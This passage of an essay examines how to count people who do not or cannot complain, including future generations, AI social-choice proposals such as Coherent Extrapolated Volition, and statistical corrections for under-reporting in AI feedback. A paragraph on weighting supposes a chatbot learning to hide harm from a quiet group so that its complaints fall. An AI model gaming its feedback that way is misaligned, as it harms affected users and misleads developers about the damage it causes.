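Kumar (2018), in *Risking Future Generations*, extends this to risks that never lead to harm. If a reckless driver narrowly misses you and your child, he has wronged you both although nobody was hurt. A policy that recklessly risks the lives of future people would similarly wrong them even if no harm resulted.

Katz (2018), in *Contractualism, Person-Affecting Wrongness and the Non-identity Problem*, agrees with Kumar that reasoning about general principles avoids the non-identity problem, but thinks it shows only that depletion is impersonally wrong, not that it wrongs Anna herself. If Katz is right, Kumar's reply amounts to the first reply.

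Another contractualist argument could give unborn people's complaints lower priority. *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss* argues that only actual people can supply the reasons contractualism needs, so positions we know someone occupies take priority over positions that may be empty. How much this would disadvantage future people depends on whether we must know who will occupy a position or only that someone will. We can't know who will be alive in 2250, but we know that someone will be unless humanity dies out.

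The remaining reply is that everyone has a right to a minimum standard of life. Anna could then have a complaint because her life falls below that standard, and nobody would need to compare it with any alternative. Parfit objected that a person who is glad to be alive would waive such a right. Hurley and Weinberg (2015) answer that her gladness shows only that she is better off existing, and that somebody may still have wronged her. An example from the philosopher James Woodward makes this plausible. An airline refuses to sell a man a ticket because of his race, and the plane crashes. He is lucky not to have been on it, but the airline still wronged him.

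It is hard to decide where to set the minimum. If it is 40, Anna has no complaint, although her ancestors could easily have left people at 80. If it is 60, she has one, but so might the children of loving parents in a poor country who could offer them only 55, and those parents would have wronged their children just by having them. *Moralischer Kontraktualismus und das Nichtidentitätsproblem* (Martin, 2024) also examines the limits of solutions that avoid comparison.

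Kumar's approach seems the most useful of the three for somebody choosing a policy, even if Katz's objection succeeds. It gives her a question she can try to answer without settling whether Anna is owed an apology: what could a person in that position reasonably object to?

### Two official representatives

A complaint in Scanlon's sense can exist without anyone voicing it, but someone must voice it for it to influence a government. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016. Under the *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015*, the Commissioner can review whether a public body is safeguarding the ability of future generations to meet their needs, and can require it to hand over relevant information unless another law forbids that. According to the Commissioner, public bodies must follow the Commissioner's recommendations and reply in writing, though the Act lets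 them depart from a recommendation if they have a good reason.

The first Commissioner rarely used this power. Senedd Research's *Back to the Future Generations Commissioner* counts two reviews by the last year of her seven-year term, one of how nine public bodies bought goods and services and the other of how the Welsh Government was carrying out the Act. The second, published as *A government fit for future generations* (2022), found "significant progress" and a shift towards long-term thinking. But that judgement came from an office whose purpose is to promote the Act, and it doesn't show what Wales would have done without a Commissioner.

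Much of the Commissioner's influence has been informal. She argued publicly against a new stretch of motorway near Newport, and in 2019 the First Minister rejected it. He cited its cost and the environmental damage, so her part in the decision is hard to measure. The Act also gives individuals little to enforce. When campaigners relied on it to challenge a school closure, a High Court judge held that its duties were general aspirations owed to a class of people and that judicial review was the wrong way to enforce them.

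Hungary's office began with more independence. Parliament created it in 2007 after a non-profit organisation lobbied for it, and in May 2008 elected Sándor Fülöp as the first ombudsman for future generations. He had a staff of about 40, according to Converge. *The Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations of Hungary and his Impact* describes his powers as "strong and very specific". Living people could bring him complaints about environmental damage, so he did not have to guess at everything the unborn might object to.

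Hungary's separate ombudsman for future generations lasted less than four years. In January 2012 the country merged its four ombudsmen into one office, and the representative of future generations became a deputy with weaker powers. AJBH's *The Role of the Ombudsman* records that Fülöp resigned that year. Many European countries have a single ombudsman, and a merger can save money. But future Hungarians had no say in this one, and the people who could weaken their representative were the ones he was supposed to restrain.

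### Speaking for people in 2060

Ordinary people, not just officials, can represent those who do not exist yet, as participants do in Future Design, a method developed in Japan. In the Intergenerational Foundation's *Designing the world with future generations in mind* (2022), the economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo traces the idea to a dinner conversation in Massachusetts. He also credits the Iroquois, who he says made important decisions by imagining themselves seven generations ahead.

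*Negotiating with the future* (Kamijo et al., 2017) tested the idea in a laboratory game. Groups of three played one after another, each group standing for a generation, and the members of each group had to agree on one of two options. A group might choose between sharing 3,600 yen and sharing 2,700. If it took the larger sum, the next group would choose between 2,700 and 1,800. If it took the smaller sum, the next group would have the same choice it had.

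In some groups, one of the three members acted as an imaginary future generation and negotiated on behalf of later players. Of these groups, 60 per cent chose the sustainable option, compared with 28 per cent of groups without such a member.

That is a large effect, but sustainability requires each successive group to show the same restraint. If each group decided independently, the chance of five in a row choosing the sustainable option would be about 8 per cent at the higher rate (0.6 to the fifth power) and under 0.2 per cent at the lower one.

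The game was also easier than real politics because everyone knew that the next players wanted more money. The spokesperson had to care about them but did not have to work out what they would want. The spokesperson may also have guessed, from being given the role, what the researchers hoped to see.

The town of Yahaba in northern Japan tried the method on real plans. Some 20 residents worked in four groups on a vision for 2060. Two groups spoke as people of the present, and the other two imagined they were already living in 2060. The two sides then negotiated. The present-day groups tended to start from current problems, while the imaginary residents were more willing to propose ambitious changes. More than half of the measures the two sides agreed on came from the imaginary residents. This shows that people will take the role seriously and that others will listen to them. Four groups in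 one town can't show much more than that, and the actual residents of 2060 may dislike what their stand-ins asked for.

### A representative nobody can dismiss

Future generations can't correct the people who speak for them. A teenager can contradict her parents, and even the woman with dementia can pull off the wristband. But someone playing a resident of 2060 could ask for a tram line because he likes trams himself, and no actual resident of 2060 could correct him. Having a language model play the part wouldn't help.

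One reply is that if nobody speaks for future people, their interests depend entirely on the goodwill of voters and companies, whom they cannot dismiss either. This justifies having some representative, but it gives us no reason to believe what a particular one claims.

A narrower mandate would help more. Nobody knows which music or religion people will prefer in 2250, but they will almost certainly want clean water, and they will want to be able to undo our mistakes. A representative who stuck to such interests would find it harder to pass off her own tastes as theirs. She could object to a nuclear waste site that nobody could later repair, and stay out of arguments about trams. But she would also have to stay silent on many questions that will matter to future people, including some where the living are badly mistaken.

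Some of the people concerned will also be born soon enough to check the guesses about what they want. A baby born in Yahaba in 2016 will be 44 in 2060. If the town keeps a record of what the imaginary residents asked for and why, she can compare it with what she wants, and the town can learn how good such guesses are. A check by people born in 2250 would come too late to help.

### Whom should an AI system count?

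Developers of AI systems face the same choice, even if they never think about it. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, discusses proposals to make AI systems act on the combined ethical views of society. He argues that there is no single combined view to find, because the answer depends on three decisions:

- **Standing:** whose views count.
- **Measurement:** how to find out what those views are.
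- **Aggregation:** how to combine them into one.

Designers cannot leave these decisions to the AI system, because any process for making them must already give somebody a say. Baum compares this to the first votes on women's suffrage, in which only men could vote.

His main example is a self-driving car that learns how fast to drive from its passengers. Going faster saves them time but uses more energy, and the pollution harms people outside the car, including people not yet born. One study he cites found that programming alone could change a car's energy efficiency by 13 per cent. If only passengers have standing, the car will learn to go fast. Similarly, training a chatbot on thumbs-up ratings gives standing only to the people who give the ratings. Baum and Slavkovik point out in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that alignment methods often combine people's values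 implicitly, so developers may not realise they have decided whom to count.

Baum thinks that leaving out children may do limited harm as long as their parents have standing, because parents invest heavily in them. He is more worried about future generations, whom people tend to value less, though how much less depends on how it is measured. Across 41 studies, estimates of the rate at which people discount the future ran from −6 per cent a year to infinity. An injury a century from now counts for less than a hundredth of the same injury today at a rate of 5 per cent, but nearly 500 times as much at −6 per cent, so a developer could defend almost any policy by choosing which study to use.

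These studies also measure only how much living people care about the future. To include future people's own views, a designer would need proxies to vote for them, and combining those votes with the votes of the living is dangerous. Suppose 8 billion people are alive, another 80 billion will be born over the next thousand years, and each gets one vote. The proxies would then hold 91 per cent of the votes, so whoever chose them would control the system. But if the unborn get no votes, a slight convenience for the living could outweigh any amount of later harm.

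Our choices also partly determine who is born, which gives rise to the non-identity problem. Baum (2024) warns in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* that people could bias an AI system based on society's aggregate values by deliberately changing who is in society, for example through fertility policy.

### Where extrapolated volition starts

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), the best-known proposal of this kind, suggested that a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, should do what humanity would want if we knew more, thought faster and were more the people we wished to be. The AI would act only where those improved wishes broadly agreed. It would start from the wishes of people alive now, so future people would have no vote.

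Yudkowsky wrote that later generations could number in the trillions or more, and he hoped to keep the living from fixing the future according to their current morals. He noted that people in 1800 would have been horrified by much of American life in 2000, and asked whether "the past [should] have a veto over the future". He proposed extrapolating people's values far enough to include the moral growth they would later be glad of. This would protect future people because the living, once wiser, would want to protect them.

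Yudkowsky also described a way this could fail, which he called a real possibility. If most people stayed selfish even after extrapolation, they might adopt a rule that let anyone with enough computing power create conscious beings and torture them. No voter would lose by it, because the victims would not exist until after the vote. His safeguard was a "Last Judge", a person who could look at the outcome and stop the system but not steer it.

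Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* adds two more protections. A minority that cared strongly about the victims could outweigh a majority that cared only a little, and the project's contributors could veto the result. But all these safeguards depend on someone alive today caring enough to object.

Arbital's defense of starting with existing humans is that they are a simple group that everyone in current politics can agree on. The dead and nonhuman animals can't withdraw their support, and living people can still choose to protect the interests of both. Toddlers can't withdraw support either, but Arbital includes them, partly because they will be present in the future that the AI shapes. A child born the following year will be present in that future too.

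Unlike people alive today, a future person may never be born. A superintelligent AI would influence who meets whom and when they have children, so there is no fixed list of future people whose wishes it could consult before it acts. A designer could still ask, as Kumar does, what anyone living in the resulting future could reasonably reject, but would have to choose proxies for those people.

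## Can complaints be reweighted to count the silent?

If a living group complains too little, a developer can count each of its complaints more than once, as Raval did for postcodes that sent few complaints. This is simpler than appointing a representative for the group. Reweighting can't recover the objections of people who will be born in 2250, because they send no complaints.

### One complaint, 25 people

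The standard method is inverse-propensity weighting. Each complaint counts as 1/p people, where p is the propensity to complain, meaning the share of harmed people in the sender's group who do so. One harmed person in five complains in group A and one in 25 in group B, so each complaint counts as five harmed people if it comes from A and 25 if it comes from B. A's 100 complaints then give an estimate of 500 harmed people and B's 40 give 1,000, which are the true figures.

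The estimate for B is much less certain. The number of harmed people who complain depends partly on chance, and each extra complaint from B moves the estimate by 25. If a system harms H people, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is √(H(1 − p)/p). The table gives this error for both groups and for two possible changes to B's weight.

| | Complaints | Weight | Estimated harmed people | Standard error |
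|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 100 | 5 | 500 | 45 |
| Group B | 40 | 25 | 1,000 | 155 |
| Group B, if its propensity is really 2% | 40 | 50 | 2,000 | 313 |
| Group B, with weights capped at 10 | 40 | 10 | 400 | 62 |

A wrong propensity can cause a larger error than chance. If only 2 per cent of harmed people in B complain, the same 40 complaints mean 2,000 harmed people. *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025), a paper on systems that recommend products or films, describes the same two weaknesses: the results depend heavily on accurate propensities, and the weights make estimates unstable. Some researchers therefore cap the weights. In the example, a cap of 10 makes B's estimate steadier but puts it below A's, so the developer would return to fixing A's faults first.

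No weight helps a group that never complains, because zero multiplied by anything is zero. Reweighting helps little more when a group rarely complains. If a system harms 1,000 people in a month and each has a one in 1,000 chance of complaining, each complaint has to count as 1,000. There is a 37 per cent chance that no complaint arrives and the estimate is zero. One complaint gives an estimate of 1,000, and two give 2,000. The estimate is right on average, but it varies so much that it is close to useless for any one month.

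### Can weights stop training from moving harm?

In the earlier example of benefit claims, training spared 300 people in A and harmed another 1,000 in B, because this cut complaints from 140 to 120. With the right weights, the training score would count harmed people instead of complaints. The score would rise from 1,500 to 2,200, so the algorithm would reject the change.

Even an inaccurate weight could have prevented this. The change removes 60 complaints from A, which count as 300 at a weight of 5, and adds 40 from B. The correct weight for B is 25, but any weight above 7.5 makes the change look bad. A developer who knows only that B is much quieter than A can still avoid some of the worst results.

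But weighting also increases the reward for silencing people in B. A chatbot's score improves by 5 if it talks someone in A out of complaining, and by 25 if it does the same to someone in B. Suppose it learns to hide harm from B so well that the group's propensity to complain falls from 4 to 2 per cent. B's 1,000 harmed people would then send 20 complaints, which at the old weight would represent only 500 people. The developer would need to re-estimate the propensities after each round of training, using evidence that the system can't influence.

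### Inspections that nobody asked for

The best evidence is a list of harmed people that doesn't depend on complaints, such as the customer databases Raval used. If there is no such list, inspectors can make one by checking places or decisions whether or not anyone has complained.

Balachandar, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025), in *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks*, did this for New York. They combined 9.6 million reports from residents, covering 139 types of problem, with about a million city inspections covering five of those types. They tried to exclude inspections prompted by complaints, which have the same bias as the complaints. For rats, they kept only inspections from weeks when inspectors had visited many other buildings in the same area, since these were probably routine.

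The model used the inspections to learn how conditions and demographics affect reporting. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.53 with later inspection results (1 would be a perfect match), compared with 0.10 for a model trained only on reports. When conditions were equally bad, neighbourhoods with higher incomes, more white residents or more graduates reported more.

The model assumes that people report the 134 types of problem without inspections much as they report the other five. That may be wrong, since Miller and Sarat found that a group slow to claim over one kind of problem can be quick to claim over another.

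Inspection also works well for AI systems that record their decisions. A benefits agency could ask experienced staff to decide a random sample of claims again. If they checked 500 cases from group B, they would find about 50 harmed people, which implies 1,000 in the whole group, with a standard error of about 134. That is slightly more precise than weighting B's complaints, even if the group's propensity to complain were known exactly. An agency that can afford such checks therefore hardly needs weights for the period the checks cover. The weights become useful between checks, while complaints keep arriving.

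The method assumes that an inspector can recognise harm from the record. This is reasonable for a wrongly refused claim, but less so for a chatbot conversation that reinforced a user's delusion, because the transcript may not show what she did next or how the conversation affected her husband.

### Several people reporting the same tree

Zhi Liu, Uma Bhandaram and Nikhil Garg found a way to estimate how readily people report without any inspections for comparison. As they explain in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, the first report of a fallen tree establishes that the tree is there. Any further reports, up to the time the city deals with it, then show how often people in that neighbourhood report a tree that exists. The simplest estimate of the reporting rate is

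λ = further reports ÷ total time observed after the first report

Suppose the city observes ten fallen trees in one neighbourhood for five days each and receives 25 further reports about them. Each tree draws 0.5 reports a day (25/50), so a tree lies for two days on average before anyone reports it. If residents of another neighbourhood send 10 further reports over the same observation time, the rate is 0.2 a day and the average delay is five days. The comparison doesn't depend on how many trees fell in each place.

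The researchers applied a more detailed version to 223,416 requests about street trees in New York. They estimated that people took an average of 2.2 days to report a hazardous tree in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. Root damage to pavements or sewers, which is harder to notice, took 111 days to report in Manhattan and 221 in Queens. Some neighbourhoods reported similar problems three times as fast as others, and reporting was generally faster in richer neighbourhoods and those with more white residents or graduates. More than 900,000 reports in Chicago also showed large differences between neighbourhoods, but the relationship between some demographic factors and reporting was different there.

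The method assumes that people report independently and at a steady rate, and that the agency records repeat reports instead of deleting them. Liu and colleagues say it works mainly for public problems and does not easily handle private ones, such as bedbugs in a flat. It therefore cannot cover many harms by AI. For example, a claimant may be the only witness to the refusal of her claim, so there will be no second report of it.

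Faults that many people encounter separately are a better fit. The researchers mention software bugs, and a chatbot that gives everyone the same wrong answer about tax is similar. The developer would have to adjust for how many people in each group had asked the question. The reports would also have to be independent, and complaints about GPT-4o's flattery probably were not, because users were reading each other's posts.

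### Floods next door

Location can also provide evidence about people who say nothing. Agostini, Pierson and Garg (2024), in *A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing*, estimated which parts of New York flooded after Hurricane Ida in 2021. If a district reports no flooding but all its neighbours do, it probably flooded too. Before considering the district's own silence, their model puts the chance of flooding at

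P(flooded) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2(θ₀ + θ₁S)))

where S is the number of flooded neighbours minus the number of dry ones, θ₀ reflects how common flooding is, and θ₁ how closely neighbours resemble each other. The researchers estimated θ₁ at 0.15 for Ida. Setting θ₀ to 0 for illustration, a district with six flooded neighbours has an 86 per cent chance of being flooded. If only 10 per cent of flooded districts like it would send a report, its silence lowers this to 84 per cent. If 90 per cent would, its silence lowers it to 38 per cent. The reporting rates that the model estimated for real districts covered roughly that range. On average they were 24 per cent higher for white residents than for black residents, and 18 per cent higher than for Hispanic residents.

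It is hard to check whether the model found the right districts. Agostini and colleagues tested it by predicting which districts residents would later report from. A version that let reporting rates vary with demographics did about as well as one that assumed the same rate everywhere, but inspectors would have gone to different places depending on which version the city used. The places chosen with the first version matched the city's population more closely, which is fairer if floods and need are spread like the population. But later reports have the same bias as earlier ones, so predicting them well can't show which version is right about the districts where no one reported.

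The model assumes that neighbouring districts tend to flood together and that nobody reports a flood that didn't happen. For an AI system, similar cases could replace neighbouring districts. If ten self-employed applicants complain about a lending model, an eleventh with similar accounts was probably misjudged too, even if he said nothing. This extension is plausible because software tends to repeat its mistakes. But people in similar circumstances may also share a reluctance to complain, and if all of them stay silent, the model will treat them as if they had been judged correctly. Assuming that every report is true is also much less safe for complaints about a chatbot than for reports of a flooded street.

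### Reweighting thumbs

In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) apply similar reasoning to chatbot ratings. They took a public collection of chatbot answers scored by GPT-4, treated those scores as the truth, and simulated users who rated only some answers and were more likely to rate bad ones. The raw share of positive ratings differed from the true share of good answers by 25 to 43 percentage points.

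Their method groups conversations by topic and estimates the response rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users in each. Without rough information about those rates, every version they tried was wrong by 22 to 33 points, and they conclude that the problem has no solution in that case. With that information, the error fell to between 4 and 13 points.

For example, suppose 1,000 answers receive 10 thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down. Those counts would result if half the answers were good, and 2 per cent of satisfied users and 4 per cent of dissatisfied ones responded. They would also result if 90 per cent were good, and about 1 per cent of satisfied users and 20 per cent of dissatisfied ones responded.

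Morandi and Viswanathan say that a developer can get the information it needs from its own feedback, by looking at how often thumbs-up arrive and how far thumbs-down outnumber them. This seems too optimistic, since both figures are the same under the two explanations above. A developer would still need outside evidence, such as staff checks of a random sample of conversations. Grouping by topic also doesn't help a quiet group of users who ask about the same things as everyone else.

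### A prototype for New York's building complaints

Aldridge, Donat and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling the Queue*, trained AI systems to sort complaints to New York's Department of Buildings, for example by sending an inspector at once or deferring the case. The training rewarded speed and penalised any difference between richer and poorer areas in the share of problems that the system correctly treated as urgent. They report nearly equal treatment across income groups, with 4 to 7 per cent fewer complaints handled. That would be a small loss, but the system is a prototype, and some of its classifiers failed on data from a year not used in training.

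The correction for under-reporting that Aldridge and colleagues propose also seems to adjust in the wrong direction. It estimates the propensity to report as 1 minus the share of complaints that are repeats. Suppose two areas each send 100 complaints, with 60 repeats in the first and 10 in the second. The formula gives propensities of 40 and 90 per cent. By Liu's reasoning, frequent repeats suggest that people report readily, so the first area should have the higher propensity. Dividing complaints by these propensities gives 250 incidents in the first area and only about 111 in the second, where people report less readily. Aldridge and colleagues elsewhere describe applying such a correction to their data as the most urgent next step, so their results may not depend on it.

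### Testing for groups that report too much

An administrator can sometimes learn from complaints with only a rough idea of each group's propensity. The test in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, by Jessica Dai and three co-authors, looks for groups that send more than their share of reports. If a group makes up 10 per cent of the population and sends 20 per cent of reports, its over-representation is 2. This number is the product of two others:

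over-representation = relative risk × relative reporting

Relative risk is the group's harm rate divided by the population's harm rate. Relative reporting is the group's number of reports per harmed person divided by the population's number of reports per harmed person. So if over-representation is at least β and relative reporting is at most b, the true relative risk is at least β/b. For example, if a group is over-represented by a factor of 1.75 and no group reports more than 1.25 times as readily as average, the group's risk is at least 1.4 times the average.

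The administrator can repeat the test after every report. The test requires more evidence when there are more groups to check, which limits the chance of ever wrongly calling any group over-represented. In the experiments, that limit was 10 per cent.

The researchers ran the test on real VAERS reports of myocarditis after COVID-19 vaccination, in the order they arrived. With β set to 2, three versions of the test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 34 to 69 reports, which would have been in February or March 2021. This is impressively early, although someone would first have had to suspect myocarditis. Health professionals are also required to report some side effects, while chatbot users have no similar duty to report a bad conversation.

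A second experiment used real mortgage applications to three large American lenders in 2019 but simulated who would report. An applicant counted as harmed if the lender refused her despite a healthy level of debt relative to income. With β at 1.2, the first group flagged had a true risk of 1.5 to 1.7 times the average under all three reporting patterns the researchers assumed. The result was worse in one setting with β at 1.6, where applicants in the most financial trouble were the most likely to report. In that setting, the least cautious version of the test first flagged groups whose risk was only 1.05 times the average.

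In two of these patterns, reporting depended on an applicant's finances, and in the third, every applicant refused by a lender sent a report. Reporting never depended directly on race, age or sex, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a harmed group is quiet for some other reason, as group B is.

B makes up half the population but sends 40 of the 140 complaints, so its over-representation is 0.57. This is its risk relative to the average multiplied by its relative reporting (1.33 × 0.43 ≈ 0.57). More reports would only confirm that B sends less than its share, so the test would almost certainly never flag B.

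A's over-representation is 1.43, although its risk is two-thirds of the average, because A reports 2.14 times as readily as average. The test could correctly flag A as over-represented and still mislead the administrator. If she assumed that no group reports more than 1.25 times as readily as average, she would conclude that A's risk was at least 1.14 times the average (1.43/1.25).

The guarantee covers only groups that the test flags, and it supports conclusions about harm only if b is large enough. An unflagged group may be safe, may rarely complain or may be small. When two groups are equally over-represented, the test usually takes longer to flag the smaller one, and the mortgage experiment left out groups with less than 0.1 per cent of applicants. If the administrator knew B's relative reporting rate, she could divide 0.57 by 0.43 to find the raised risk, but she would again be using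 inverse-propensity weighting.

### Whose interests should count more?

Even a developer who knew exactly whom a system harmed would have to decide how much harm to one group the benefits to another could justify. Chakraborty and colleagues proposed one answer in *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual method of training a chatbot on people's ratings, normally pools everyone's ratings into a single reward. MaxMin-RLHF instead learns a separate reward for each group of people with similar preferences, and trains the chatbot to do as well as possible for whichever group is worst off.

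This protects minorities, but it can increase total harm. Suppose a change would reduce the number of people harmed in B from 1,000 to 950 and raise the number in A from 500 to 900. B would still be the worst-off group but slightly better off than before, so the change counts as an improvement under the rule, even though the total number of people harmed rises from 1,500 to 1,850.

Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, describe a less drastic rule. It maximises total welfare on condition that nobody falls below a chosen floor. They represent what person n cares about as a list of numbers, θₙ, and the overall effect of the system's choices as another list, ψ. Her welfare is θₙ·ψ, found by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. They prove that the best system under this rule is one that maximises

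Σ(wₙ + ηₙ) θₙ·ψ

where wₙ is each person's ordinary weight and ηₙ is extra weight. The extra weight is above zero only for people who would otherwise fall below the floor. In the example, a rule that no group's harm rate may exceed 10 per cent would leave B with 1,000 harmed people, and the developer would have no reason to harm another 400 people in A.

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested their rule on the preferences of 2,387 people about chatbot answers. When they maximised total welfare without a floor, some people did worse than if the chatbot had chosen between answers at random. A floor prevented this but lowered average welfare, and a higher floor lowered it more. Most of that loss came from protecting a small number of people.

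They also describe a rule that works in the opposite direction, reducing the weight of anyone whose preferences would burden other people too much. A passenger who wants her self-driving car to speed through a village might keep some influence over the car, but less than the villagers would have under equal weights.

A developer can't use any of these rules to find silent people. Group A sends 1 complaint per 100 members and group B sends 0.4, so a developer who judged by raw complaints would think A was the worst off and protect it. A person who has never expressed a preference also has no θₙ to include in the calculation. The developer needs to correct the evidence about who is harmed before it can sensibly decide whose harm matters most.

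### False and invented complaints

Weighting multiplies mistaken complaints along with sound ones. When one unharmed person in 200 also complains, as in the earlier example, the weights turn A's 148 complaints into about 740 harmed people and B's 85 into 2,125, when the true numbers are 500 and 1,000. A developer who knew the share of unharmed people who complain, f, could correct for this with

harm rate = (c − f) / (p − f)

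where c is complaints per head. For B, this gives (0.0085 − 0.005)/(0.04 − 0.005), or 10 per cent, which is right. But the answer is very sensitive to f. If the developer believed that f was 0.7 per cent instead of 0.5, it would estimate only about 455 harmed people in B. It would usually be better to investigate the complaints first and give weight only to those that prove justified, provided that investigators don't reject complaints from B merely because they are badly written.

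Weights also give people a reason to cheat. Twenty fake complaints in B's name would add 500 imaginary victims, the same as the number of real victims in A. Checking each complainant's identity would prevent some of this but would also deter people who fear reprisals.

Some ways of combining preferences make it pointless for real participants to exaggerate. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove this for rules that consider only which side each person takes on a question, not how strongly they feel. But under these rules, a large majority who barely care can outvote a few people with a great deal at stake. The loss of welfare can in principle be unlimited, although it was modest in the four sets of real preferences they examined. The rules also assume that every participant exists, so they don't protect against invented ones.

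Using weights to decide where to investigate is safer than feeding them straight into training, because twenty invented complaints would waste some of an inspector's time but would not change the system's objective.

### Who belongs to which group?

A weight that is correct for a group as a whole can be badly wrong for its subgroups. Suppose half of B are recent migrants and half are long-settled residents. The system harms 800 migrants, of whom 2 per cent complain, and 200 settled residents, of whom 12 per cent complain. B still has 1,000 harmed people and sends 40 complaints, 16 from migrants and 24 from settled residents. If the developer gave every complaint a weight of 25, it would estimate 400 harmed migrants and 600 harmed settled residents, and would probably help the settled residents first, even though four times as many migrants were harmed.

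Separate weights for the two halves would solve this if the developer knew both propensities. But smaller groups send fewer complaints, so each estimate would be less certain. The standard error for the migrants alone would be about 200 people, larger than for the whole of B. The developer would also have to record who was a migrant, which some migrants might reasonably fear more than a wrong decision.

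People will disagree about where to draw such boundaries, and a developer might choose the ones that make its system look best. The test for over-represented groups partly avoids this problem because it allows groups to overlap. In the mortgage experiment, it checked 115 combinations of race, sex and age at once. An outside body could add any group that people worried about, though the test would then need somewhat more evidence for every group.

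### What about the people who did complain?

Someone in A might object that her complaint counts for only a fifth as much as one from B. The developer can answer most of this objection by keeping redress separate from correction. Her case deserves the same hearing as anyone else's. The weights are used to estimate how many other people had the same problem, and her complaint is weaker evidence of unreported harm than one from a group that seldom complains.

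The objection is stronger when people want different things. At the planning meeting described earlier, 40 people spoke against a block of flats and 12 spoke for it, although 4,000 residents opposed it and 6,000 supported it. Counting each opponent as 100 people and each supporter as 500 would reproduce those totals, but the board could calculate these weights only if it already knew how many residents were on each side. If it guessed that each supporter stood for 300 people, it would count 3,600 in favour against 4,000 opposed and reject the flats.

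Even with correct weights, each supporter would speak for 499 people who never asked her to. An opponent who gave up his evening to attend could fairly say that he lost because of a calculation and that nobody asked those residents what they wanted.

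## Can silent people be asked, or their answers simulated?

The planning board could have asked the residents who stayed at home. If it had telephoned 400 randomly chosen adults and all had answered, about 240 would have favoured the flats, give or take 10 or so by chance. Seeking out people's objections instead of waiting for complaints is called solicitation. Like a police patrol, it can find problems that nobody has reported. But people can ignore a telephone call as easily as they can skip a public meeting.

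### Chasing the people who don't reply

In *The Problem of Non-Response in Sample Surveys* (1946), the statisticians Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz proposed a partial solution, which is to mail a questionnaire and then interview a random sample of the people who did not return it.

Suppose a benefits agency writes to 1,000 randomly chosen claimants and asks what they earned and what they received. It finds that it underpaid 30 (10 per cent) of the 300 who reply. It then sends interviewers to the homes of 70 of the other 700, chosen at random, and finds that it underpaid 21 (30 per cent) of them. Its best estimate for all claimants is now 24 per cent (0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 30), more than twice the rate among those who replied by post.

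The interviewers have to reach nearly everyone on their list. If they reached only 50 of the 70, and the agency had underpaid 15 of those 50, the underpaid share of all 70 could be anywhere from 21 to 50 per cent. The estimate for all claimants would then lie between 18 and 38 per cent, before allowing for chance. That range is still far more informative than the postal replies alone.

The answers also depend on how the questions are worded. A claimant who doesn't know that the agency underpaid her will say no if asked whether it harmed her, but she can say what she earned in March. She may also be wary of an interviewer who works for the agency that pays her, so an independent one would probably learn more.

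Outreach can also mean meeting people through a food bank, a mosque or a tenants' group, with an interpreter and some payment for their time. This can reach people who never open official letters. But the group chooses who attends, so these meetings can reveal a fault without showing how common it is.

### Balancing a panel of volunteers

Surveys suit questions that people can answer in a few minutes. For harder ones, such as how a chatbot should treat a suicidal teenager, organisers can set up a citizens' panel, whose members hear evidence and discuss it before making recommendations. Few people have time for that. Climate Assembly UK sent 30,000 invitations for its 110 places, and about 1,700 people volunteered. Some 63 per cent of the volunteers had the highest level of education the organisers asked about, compared with 27 per cent of the population.

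Organisers correct for this with quotas, but quotas can leave some volunteers with almost no chance of a seat. In *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*, Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021) designed a lottery over all the panels that meet the quotas. It makes the lowest chance of any volunteer as high as the quotas allow, then does the same for the next lowest, and so on.

For example, a panel might have two seats and need one man and one woman, and one graduate and one non-graduate. The volunteers are eight women with degrees, two men with degrees, one woman without a degree and one man without. The panel must pair either a woman with a degree and the man without one, or a man with a degree and the woman without one. If the organiser tossed a coin between these pairings, each woman with a degree would have a 6.25 per cent chance of a seat and each man with a degree would have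 25 per cent. The method of Flanigan and her co-authors would choose the first pairing 80 per cent of the time, which gives all ten graduates a 10 per cent chance. The man without a degree would have an 80 per cent chance and the woman without one 20 per cent, because no other volunteer could replace either of them under the quotas.

Organisers had used the lottery for more than 40 panels by the time the paper came out. It is fair to people who volunteer, but it can't select those who don't, and quotas only partly make up for their absence. Suppose half the population trusts public bodies and half doesn't, whatever their education, and that 5 per cent of the trusting half would volunteer but only 0.5 per cent of the others. A panel of 110 could match the population perfectly on age, sex and education and still contain about 100 people who trust public bodies.

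Organisers can add a quota for an attitude if they know how common it is, as Climate Assembly UK did for concern about climate change. But someone who never gives her name to an official body, because she fears deportation or a violent husband, won't volunteer, so no quota can include her.

### The public writes a constitution

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked the public to write a chatbot's objective. They used Constitutional AI, a method that trains a model to prefer answers that fit a written list of principles, which Anthropic calls a constitution. Huang, Liao and colleagues recruited 1,002 American adults and matched them to the population by age, gender, income and region, but not by race (*Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024).

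The researchers excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. The filter makes sense for a questionnaire about chatbots, but it also removed people who know little about chatbots and might still be affected by one through a doctor, an employer or a spouse.

Participants voted on short statements about how an AI should behave and could add their own after 30 votes. They submitted 1,127 statements, which moderators cut to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense and anything they judged irrelevant. The moderators rejected "The AI should report illegal activity", for instance, because changing the constitution could not give the model that ability.

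To choose among the rest, Huang and colleagues used software to sort the participants into two groups that tended to vote alike. A statement's score was

score = share of group 1 that agrees × share of group 2 that agrees

and statements needed about 0.72 to get in. One with 90 per cent support in one group and 85 per cent in the other would score 0.77 and pass. One with 95 and 60 per cent would score 0.57 and fail, however small the second group was.

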